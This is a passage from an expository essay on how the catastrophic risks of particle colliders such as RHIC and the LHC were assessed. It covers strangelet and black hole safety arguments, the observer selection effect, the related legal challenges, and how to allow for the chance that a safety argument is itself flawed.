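Kent thought even the revised bounds were too high to rely on alone. The supernova bound allows 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the lunar bounds allows 60,000. (Kent's 2003 article mistakenly doubled the second figure, and accounts based on it may still do so; a corrected text appeared in 2015.) Expected deaths are negligible only if they are well below one, which in a population of 6 billion means a risk well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even the most favourable lunar bound allows about an eighth of an expected death, so it meets that test only if one regards that number as negligible.

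Kent then compared the collider with nuclear waste. Britain's radiation protection board told operators of disposal sites to go on reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. The people most exposed usually number a few hundred at most, and the accidents in question might kill about five of them. A collider held to the same number of expected deaths would need a yearly risk below

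(10⁻⁶ × 5) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵.

This still ignores future generations. Counting the 10¹⁷ lives that might otherwise follow over the next billion years makes the loss about ten million times greater and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

Regulators treat radiation more strictly than many other hazards, and a different starting point would give a different limit. But the exact figures matter less than Kent's complaint that nobody at Brookhaven or CERN had compared the collider with any existing standard. The supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, two million times the limit that ignores future people. Only the version with the most favourable assumptions, at 10⁻²² per year, comes close to the stricter limit.

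### Replies to Kent

Busza and colleagues replied that theory was enough by itself. They said a catastrophe would require several robust theoretical arguments to fail together, and they trusted the established theory of quarks wherever it indicated a safety margin of many powers of ten. Kent thought this might be defensible, but pointed out that the laboratory had reassured the public with an argument based on cosmic rays.

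Dar and colleagues had less faith in theory. They wrote that existing theoretical tools could not settle whether RHIC might make a strangelet, so they relied on evidence from stars. The arguments are also not fully independent. The committee used the same kind of rough model to judge whether strange matter is stable and what charge it has, so one error could undermine both judgments. The case against production is stronger because it also draws on data from earlier accelerators. Together these arguments make a strangelet disaster very improbable, but nobody derived a figure from them to compare with 10⁻¹⁵.

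Defenders of the collider could also say that an upper bound on the risk is not an estimate of it, and Kent agreed. The bound may be high only because similar collisions have not happened often enough in nature, and Busza and colleagues rightly noted that finding a scenario in which a bound fails does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. The figure of 60,000 expected deaths therefore shows that the Moon's survival, under those assumptions, was not enough to prove RHIC safe, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

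Another objection was that Kent's limits ignored the benefits of research and would bring science to a halt. Kent accepted that benefits count, but doubted that strict limits would do so much damage. More theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the RHIC risk bounds a great deal. This would have delayed the project but probably not ended it.

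Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the collider with asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across strikes the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might well wipe out humanity. Since some people might survive, the yearly risk of extinction from such a strike is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ per year. The supernova bound is slightly above this limit, and the weakest of the lunar bounds is a thousand times above it.

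Kent rejected the test itself. Nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so humanity may not have to accept the natural risk. The comparison cannot justify imposing a new risk on people who have not agreed to it, but it can still help set priorities, since it suggests that asteroid defence might save more lives than further study of strangelets.

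### The observer selection effect

All of these bounds treat survival as evidence of safety. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a problem with this that the Brookhaven report had missed, the observer selection effect. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so anyone who looks back will find that it has survived, however common such disasters are. Even if vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the inhabitants of an extremely lucky region would still see a long and peaceful past.

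Astronomers can reduce this bias by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice it. If Mars had collapsed into strange matter, its gravity would still act on the other planets, but astronomers would no longer see a planet there. They can also see planets passing in front of other stars, and many stars more than 10 billion years old. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that this evidence largely removes the bias in estimating the risk from strangelets and black holes, unless the destruction of another planet would have led to the destruction of ours.

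No such remedy exists for vacuum decay. It spreads at the speed of light, so the first sign of it would arrive together with the destruction. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t* after the Big Bang, and let *τ* be the average time between catastrophes in a given region. A region stays intact until time *t* with probability e^(−*t*/*τ*), so observers should find themselves on planets with formation dates distributed as

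*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/*τ*).

If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. A date that late would have only a 0.1 per cent chance if catastrophes came every 1.1 billion years on average, and even less if they came more often. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the natural rate of catastrophe below one per billion years. They took from the Brookhaven report that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year.

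Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) identified a mistake in the first version of this argument, which had applied the formation date to catastrophes in general. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's age is not evidence about that rate. The factor e^(−*t*/*τ*) makes sense only for a catastrophe that could also have ruined the region before the planet formed, such as vacuum decay. In their revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the formation date only for scenarios, notably vacuum decay, that evidence from other planets and stars does not constrain.

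Kent disputed the factor of 1,000 too. Under the Brookhaven report's more cautious assumptions, natural disasters might be only ten times as frequent as artificial ones, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Kent also rejected the claim that 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small", since it is still 1,000 times the limit derived from radiation policy.

By then RHIC had been running for five years. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) treat the missed selection effect as a proven flaw in a safety argument the laboratory had relied on. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument and note that any step could contain an error. Missing the selection effect was a real flaw, but it mattered much less for strangelets than for vacuum decay, because a strangelet disaster would have shown up in stars and planets that astronomers could already observe.

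## Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sits in a ring-shaped tunnel, 27 kilometres around, under the French-Swiss border. Physicists designed it to smash protons together at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times the energy of its nearest rival, and switched it on in 2008. Some people feared that a collision would create a black hole, an object whose gravity is so strong that not even light escapes, and that the black hole would swallow the Earth. Between 1999 and 2008, physicists gave three reasons for dismissing the danger.

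### How the safety case changed

In 1999 Busza and colleagues considered black holes as well as strangelets in their review for Brookhaven. They found that gravity between the colliding particles was too weak to create a black hole by so many powers of ten that refining their rough calculation seemed pointless. They wrote that a collider powerful enough to be dangerous was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that even Francesco Calogero, a physicist who took the strangelet risk seriously, thought the calculation "simple, hence quite reliable".

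The calculation assumed that space has only three dimensions. In 2001 two pairs of theorists, Steven Giddings with Scott Thomas and Savas Dimopoulos with Greg Landsberg, worked out what might happen if it has more. In three dimensions, gravity becomes four times as strong when the distance halves. Each extra dimension doubles that factor at distances smaller than the dimension itself, so gravity could be very strong inside a collision. If so, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

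CERN asked a panel of six physicists, one of them from CERN, to review the risk again. They reported in 2003 that the LHC would make black holes if these theories were right, but the black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that a black hole gives off radiation and so loses mass. The smaller it is, the hotter it gets and the faster it shrinks, so a black hole from the LHC should vanish almost at once.

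Nobody has observed Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert whose earlier work had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. In 2007 CERN set up a new safety group, and one of its members, Michelangelo Mangano, joined Giddings in looking for a safety argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

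### Giddings and Mangano's argument

*Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) first argued that such black holes should decay without relying on Hawking's derivation, parts of which rest on doubtful assumptions. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. A black hole made from two ordinary particles has no conserved property that ordinary particles lack, so no conservation law prevents it from turning back into them, which should take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

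They then supposed that this was wrong and the black holes were stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that collide to form them are charged. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes throughout the Earth's history, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or, for the heaviest, inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun are still here, so stable black holes with a charge must be harmless.

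To be dangerous, a black hole would therefore have to be neutral as well as stable. It could lose its charge by creating pairs of particles in the strong electric field around it, but that process depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Although Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate, they assumed that this could happen.

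A neutral black hole poses the same problem as a fast strangelet. One made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth or the Sun because only gravity would slow it, but a few of those made at the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth to capture them. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence that neutral black holes are safe.

Giddings and Mangano next asked how fast a captured black hole would grow. It gains mass at a rate of

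growth rate = π*r*² × *ρ* × *v*,

where *r* is the distance within which it can capture matter, *ρ* is the density of its surroundings and *v* is the speed at which it meets them. At first *r* is far smaller than an atom, because the black hole has to overcome the electrical forces that hold each nucleus in place.

How long growth takes depends mainly on the crossover scale, the distance beyond which gravity returns to its familiar strength. A black hole whose reach is shorter than this grows with the help of the much stronger short-range gravity. Beyond it, the black hole must rely on ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a light object. On the fastest assumptions, the last stage of growth inside the Earth works out at roughly

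600 billion years ÷ crossover scale in ångströms.

At a crossover scale of 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom), this stage takes 3 billion years and the one before it takes about as long. Together they exceed the roughly 5 billion years that the Sun has left. Smaller scales give even longer times. But at 0.2 millimetres, close to the largest value that experiments then allowed, the figure is only 300,000 years.

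For the larger scales, Giddings and Mangano needed something dense enough to stop a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray. A white dwarf, the remnant of a burnt-out star, packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Such a black hole typically slows down over about 3 million kilometres in matter as dense as the Earth, but over about 1.5 kilometres near the centre of a white dwarf. Once stopped, it would grow some 19,000 times faster than in the Earth. If the crossover scale were 15 ångströms or more, it would destroy the star within several million years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

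| Crossover scale | Last stage of growth in the Earth | Do old white dwarfs rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 ångströms | More than 40 billion years | Not established |
| 15 to 200 ångströms | 3 to 40 billion years | Yes |
| Above 200 ångströms | Less than 3 billion years, possibly 300,000 | Yes |

Any crossover scale large enough to endanger the Earth would also have destroyed the white dwarfs, so the two ranges leave no gap. Their overlap, between 15 and 200 ångströms, leaves room for error. If black holes grew ten times faster in the Earth than calculated, the safe limit would fall from 200 to 20 ångströms, and the ranges would still overlap.

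A white dwarf is suitable only if it is about as heavy as the Sun or heavier and has a weak magnetic field, since a strong field drains energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Even on their most pessimistic assumptions about cosmic rays, more than 100 black holes would form in such a star in 50 million years. Neutron stars are far denser and would stop a black hole almost immediately, but they provide only supporting evidence because their magnetic fields are so strong.

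Like the Los Alamos physicists, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They used the fastest possible growth rate for black holes inside the Earth and the slowest for those inside stars.

CERN's safety group relied on their paper in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), along with a general count of natural collisions. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of all the LHC's planned collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun. The group used the same count to argue against the risk of vacuum decay, though the observer selection effect makes survival much weaker evidence there. For strangelets, it had new data from RHIC. The particles produced in RHIC's collisions fitted a simple model based on temperature and density, which implied that the LHC would make even fewer strangelets than RHIC,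 if strangelets exist at all.

### Plaga's objection

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the safety case had left out an intermediate possibility. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and those that never do. Plaga used a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a small black hole evaporates slowly but radiates more as it gains mass. Once captured, it might grow for a few milliseconds, until its radiation held back any further matter.

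In Plaga's example, the black hole would settle at about a kilogram and give off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second, or 1,300 times the heat that flows from the Earth's interior. Near the Earth's surface, it would look like a continuous nuclear explosion. In a white dwarf, it would go unnoticed, because it would never consume the star and its output would be about 10,000 times smaller than the star's ordinary heat loss. The existence of old white dwarfs therefore could not rule out a black hole of this kind.

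Plaga also found a possible gap in the safety argument for the lightest black holes. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with at least three times the mass at which quantum effects on gravity become important, because theory is unreliable below that. But the LHC might make lighter ones, and nobody could be sure that white dwarfs would stop them. Plaga proposed raising the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time and checking for signs of danger before each increase. He also proposed that the detectors, which were due to record only about one collision in ten million, check for such signs and trigger an immediate halt if they found any.

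Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. They calculated that a black hole of the size Plaga described would emit about a ten-millionth of a watt, some 10²³ times less than Plaga had claimed. They said Plaga had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and radius where extra dimensions make it invalid, and that the white-dwarf bounds would apply even to this scenario.

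Plaga answered in a revised paper that they had used the standard evaporation formula, which the scenario was meant to replace. They had also said nothing about the lighter black holes.

Casadio, Fabi and Harms then tested the idea in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009) by solving the equations for growth and evaporation together. They found that a black hole from the LHC would either shrink from the start or grow briefly and then evaporate, without reaching the stage of rapid growth. Plaga accepted the calculation but objected to the value they had chosen for one uncertain quantity, the mass at which a black hole begins to behave in the ordinary four-dimensional way. If that mass were above about 13,000 kilograms, the growth would be catastrophic, and Plaga thought experiments had not excluded such values.

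Plaga showed that the white-dwarf argument fails against at least one conceivable kind of black hole, and Giddings and Mangano's reply did not fully address this. But Plaga's disaster requires suitable extra dimensions, a disputed account of evaporation and the right value for a quantity nobody has measured. The model's creators did not think it led to catastrophe. The objection is a better reason for taking the precautions Plaga proposed, which would have delayed the LHC's work somewhat, than for cancelling the machine.

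### The lawsuits

Opponents also went to court. Judges can usually stop an activity that endangers life, and in 1946 an American appeals court, ruling on coal mining beneath a railway, said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In the best-known LHC case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the collider. The court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction.

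Opponents in Europe faced a different obstacle because CERN, as an intergovernmental organisation, has immunity from legal process in both France and Switzerland. By the time *The Black Hole Case* appeared in 2009, courts had decided only that they could not hear the question of whether the LHC was safe. No lawsuit had led to a ruling on the merits, and Johnson saw none that was likely to.

### How Johnson would judge the experts

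A judge who heard such a case could hardly check the physics. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, explains why relying on experts is also difficult. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, so almost anyone qualified to assess the LHC has some connection with it. A full assessment may also need knowledge that only the experiment can supply, such as how many dimensions space has. When the calculated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be much larger than the risk itself.

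The people who assessed the LHC's safety had especially close ties to it. The first version of the safety group's report listed all five members under CERN's theory division, though a revision that September listed one of them, Igor Tkachev, with only a Moscow affiliation. Mangano, a member of the group, had also co-written the paper it relied on. Giddings worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting post.

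Johnson also describes how physicists avoided stating probabilities. After the trouble over RHIC's risk bounds, CERN's chief science officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero rather than very small. When an audience member at a 2008 CERN talk congratulated John Ellis, a theorist in the safety group, on never having used the word "probability", Ellis replied, "Absolutely."

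Ellis then described contacting the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million. Rees told him he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. The figure equals the supernova bound that Dar and colleagues had calculated for RHIC, so people may have mistaken a bound on another collider's risk for an estimate of the LHC's.

Without figures, the wording could grow stronger as it passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee said the group had provided "proof" of safety. Physicists also ridiculed the question. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* there was a minuscule chance that the LHC would make dragons that would eat us. As Johnson points out, quantum mechanics allows a minute chance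 of almost anything, but the critics worried about black holes because published theories predicted the LHC could make them.

In 2010 Ellis told Physics World that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion". Johnson thinks this supports the suspicion that the research was meant to reach a particular result. Ellis explained that every new worry comes back to the cosmic-ray argument, and added that the public had a right to see CERN demonstrate its case. But the outcome was less obvious than he implied, because the simplest form of that argument fails for neutral black holes, and Giddings and Mangano had to look beyond the Earth and the Sun.

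Since judges cannot settle the physics, Johnson wants them to examine how the experts reached their conclusion. *The Black Hole Case* proposes looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias. Judges could consider who chose the assessors, what the assessors stood to lose and how their community treats dissent. They could also ask how many judgement calls the argument requires, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias.

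Another test is whether experts apply the same standards to other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk from the LHC essentially nonexistent, but she warned when discussing the financial crisis that experts can be shortsighted, have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. Johnson notes that Randall recognised the tension and did not know how to resolve it.

Two accidents in building the LHC support Johnson's concern about faulty work. In 2007 a magnet unit from Fermilab, an American laboratory, burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. A year later a bad electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. Neither accident involved black holes, but both show that skilled people can miss basic errors even after repeated checks.

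Johnson's preference for simple arguments fits the history less well. The simplest argument dates from 1999. Calogero trusted it because it was simple, but within two years theorists undermined it by questioning an assumption that hardly anyone had noticed. The 2008 argument is long partly because Giddings and Mangano worked through many ways they might be wrong.

Each new safety argument needed fewer assumptions. In 1999 physicists assumed that a collider could not make black holes, in 2003 they assumed only that black holes evaporate, and in 2008 they assumed neither. Johnson sees the changes as a sign that CERN was defending a fixed conclusion, but people who only wanted to reassure the public could have stopped earlier. Johnson also says that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004, though Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate before they reached the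 detector walls. They had added an argument in case that was wrong.

CERN also had a reasonable motive for avoiding figures. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that physicists are wrong about evaporation, and the public may mistake a bound for an estimate. Johnson, like Kent, thinks a bound can still be useful as a worst case, especially when the benefits are hard to measure. His argument is stronger. CERN could have said that it had no meaningful number, as Bethe did about the atmosphere, instead of telling its officials to say the risk was zero.

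Johnson's method can help in deciding how much independent checking to demand, but it cannot show that a conclusion is false, because a biased assessor may still be right. For the LHC, a court or government could have asked for a review by physicists with no role at CERN, perhaps from other fields, and for a published answer to each of Plaga's points.

### What uneventful running shows

The LHC reached 8 TeV in its first run and 13 TeV in 2015 without causing a disaster, which counts against theories that predict a quick one. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who campaigned against the collider, calculated that the Earth might last only slightly more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. Hermann Nicolai, a specialist in gravity, had already examined Rössler's argument at CERN's request and found it invalid and inconsistent. The LHC has never quite reached its design energy,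 but more than a decade at nearly that level makes Rössler's prediction even less credible. Plaga's black holes would also have been obvious at once if the Earth had captured any near the collider.

The same uneventful years provide almost no evidence about slow growth. In the worst cases that Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would need tens or hundreds of thousands of years to threaten the Earth, and nobody would notice it for most of that time. The case against such black holes depends on evidence from white dwarfs and the theory that black holes evaporate, as it did in 2008.

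The LHC's safe operation does not prove that the decision to run it was sound. If the collider had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of immediate disaster, it would still have had a 99.9 per cent chance of running safely.

### The 2025 survey on vacuum decay

Physicists remain wary of giving figures for remote catastrophes. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues approached 105 physicists and received 20 replies. They asked how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable, meaning that it is not in its lowest energy state. Vacuum decay requires a metastable vacuum. The average answer was 45.6 per cent.

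Few respondents held a view close to that average. Seven gave 70 to 95 per cent, mostly because the standard theory of particle physics predicts a metastable vacuum when applied at very high energies. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, and many of them doubted that the theory holds at those energies. The other six chose 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody knows. With so few replies and such different reasons, the average is weak evidence of how likely metastability is.

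The researchers also asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. The average answer was 18.8 per cent, but 11 of the 20 said zero, some of them reasoning that nature would already have triggered it. Five gave 90 per cent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. They had in mind technologies including particle accelerators as large as the Sun. Stone and colleagues say their results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned facilities.

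Some physicists declined to take part in the survey because they feared the press would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear may have led some respondents, probably without realising it, to give lower answers on whether technology could trigger decay. One respondent wrote that the survey reminded them of the people who had claimed CERN would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

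## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

Able physicists had twice published confident arguments that colliders were safe, without noticing gaps in those arguments. One left out extra dimensions, and the other left out the observer selection effect. In 2008 Ord and colleagues asked how much the possibility of such gaps should change our view of a tiny calculated risk. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

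### How one in a billion becomes one in a million

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The report gives P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the public needs to know P(*X*), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

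A catastrophe can come about in two ways. Either the argument is sound and the very unlikely event happens anyway, or the argument fails and the catastrophe happens. Adding the two gives

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

This follows from the basic rules of probability, so any dispute is about which numbers to put in. Ord and colleagues supposed that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw. They also supposed that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again one in 1,000. The total is

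(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been wrong. A report that calls a catastrophe impossible is open to the same correction, because it sets only P(*X* | *A*) to zero.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. An extra one-in-a-million chance makes no practical difference to a 10 per cent risk, and it is too small to worry about when the danger is a house fire. But for a disaster that would kill a billion people, it adds 1,000 expected deaths.

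### The floor and the ceiling

The last part of the formula is the floor on risk:

P(*X*) ≥ P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In the example, the floor is one in a million, and more precise work within the same argument cannot lower it. If the report had found a risk of one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Lowering the floor requires either a more reliable argument or a separate reason to think that no harm would follow if the argument were wrong.

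The chance that the argument fails, P(not *A*), is a ceiling on what failure can add to the risk. In the example the ceiling is one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher than the floor. Failure would add that much only if every flawed argument ended in catastrophe, but a bridge will usually stand even if an engineer makes a mistake in calculating its strength. Readers often mistake a one-in-1,000 chance that an argument is wrong for a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster.

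The floor is also only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. If those numbers are the highest values that seem possible, the result is another ceiling.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about the values that go into it. Ord and colleagues thought this left out mistakes in arithmetic and failures of the underlying theory, so they divided an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model that applies the theory to particular bodies, choosing, for example, whether to include the other planets, and uses it to calculate the asteroid's path.

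The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, but it will do for many asteroids. If *T* and *M* mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and *C* that the calculation is correct, then

P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*).

If the theory has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the model one in 100 and the calculation one in 1,000, the argument has about a 1.2 per cent chance of failing, mostly because of the model.

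The formula makes the model's adequacy depend on the theory's because a flawed theory can lead to a flawed model. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, so the theory was incomplete and so was the model based on it. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model alone, because its designers understood nuclear reactions but left out an important one. Calculations can also fail through simple mistakes, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

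### How often arguments fail

No one has counted the errors in safety reports, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. One study found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the cases researchers checked, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues inferred that a risk analyst might get 1 in 1,000 simple calculations wrong.

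Retractions have since become more common. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. The rise may be due more to fraud than to error. Ord and colleagues cited a finding that 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. But among 181 retracted papers with Latin American authors, *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes only 21.5 per cent to error and 63 per cent to misconduct. If that share of errors held worldwide, which a sample from one region cannot establish, journals would be retracting only about one paper in 8,000 for honest error, though many flawed papers are never retracted.

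Ord and colleagues also cited a 2004 study by García-Berthou and Alcaraz, who found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results they checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that García-Berthou and Alcaraz had misused a test in their other main analysis, which looked for oddities in the last digits of published numbers. This did not affect the 11 per cent figure, but many of the mistakes behind that figure were trivial. Three of the 21 in *Nature* came from a single table that gave a value as 0.001, presumably in place of "less than 0.001".

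Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, then collected more data and found that the digits were unevenly distributed after all, though probably not because of errors. They admitted that they and everyone before them had also missed that the digits need not be evenly distributed in error-free papers. So three sets of researchers looking for mistakes had each overlooked something, although none of the oversights was dangerous.

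Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and Ord and colleagues allowed that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If errors followed a normal distribution, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty about six times in ten million. They differed by that much in 2.4 per cent of comparisons in particle physics and 2.0 per cent in medicine. Even for stable particles, which are easier to study, the figure was 0.7 per cent.

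Physicists therefore seem to estimate their uncertainties no better than medical researchers do. But a measurement can miss the true value by five times its stated uncertainty and still be close to it, if that uncertainty was small. Such an error would hardly matter to an argument with a safety margin of many powers of ten.

The same problem affects all these error rates. Failures are common but rarely dangerous if they include every misprint, and much rarer but more dangerous if they include only collapses of the case for safety. Anyone using the formula has to choose one definition and keep to it, because combining the frequency of misprints with the danger of a collapse would greatly exaggerate the risk.

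### Thirty steps

Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Ord and colleagues supposed that each of the roughly 30 steps in the supernova argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake in the modelling or calculation. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3 per cent.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that only 1.4 per cent of one common type of statistical result were grossly inconsistent with the other numbers given, but 12.9 per cent of articles contained at least one such error. The average article had about 15 results of this type. If the errors had occurred independently, about 19 per cent of articles would have contained one, so treating every step of an argument as independent can overstate the chance that it contains an error.

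Ord and colleagues wrote that a 0.3 per cent chance of failure would "easily overshadow" the argument's risk bound of two in a billion per year. This comes close to confusing the floor with the ceiling. Failure adds more than two in a billion only if the chance of catastrophe given failure exceeds

(2 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ 0.003 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.5 million. That may well be so, but the number of steps cannot show it.

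### The numbers for the Large Hadron Collider

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the harm that society might accept. They took a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. They doubted that the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was much below one in 1,000, but for the sake of argument allowed one in 10,000. The chance of catastrophe given failure would then have to satisfy

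P(*X* | not *A*) ≤ 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0015,

which is 0.15 per cent.

They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word on safety. They stressed that their numbers were illustrative, but said they could find no plausible combination of values that met the limit without further argument.

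Their own earlier example comes close to supplying one, since it puts the chance of catastrophe given failure at one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. With a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, that gives 650 expected deaths, which is within the limit. There are also reasons to put the chance of catastrophe lower, because Giddings and Mangano's argument had several layers, all of which would have to fail, and even then the LHC could make black holes only if space has suitable extra dimensions.

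However, 1,000 expected deaths is a generous limit. Kent wanted it to be well below one. Even a limit of one death would require the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument failed to be below about 1.5 in a million, which is much harder to defend. The calculation therefore can't establish whether the LHC was safe enough, but it shows how confident its defenders needed to be to meet any given limit.

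### What to believe if the argument fails

The chance of catastrophe if a safety argument fails is the hardest number to find. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggests that when an argument fails, we should go back to what we would have believed without it. For example, an election model might give the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. If the model is broken and we know nothing else about the race, that chance goes back to 50 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance that the model is broken therefore lowers the incumbent's chance of winning to about 99.5 per cent and raises the chance of losing from one in a billion to about one in 200.

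Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, because the final probability is a weighted average of what the argument supports and what we would believe without it. The true probability can be only slightly lower than an estimate of one in a billion but much higher, so the errors would not cancel out even if, as some people object, a flawed model were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate.

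Doubt about an argument doesn't change a probability estimate if the probability is the same whether the argument is right or wrong. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but Alexander points out that nobody has more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

A new physics experiment has no obvious equivalent of 50 per cent. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* warns that not knowing a probability does not determine its value. It could be one in 100 or one in a million, and any error in the guess changes the final answer by the same proportion. If the true chance of catastrophe given failure is one in a million and someone guesses one in 1,000, the floor is 1,000 times too high.

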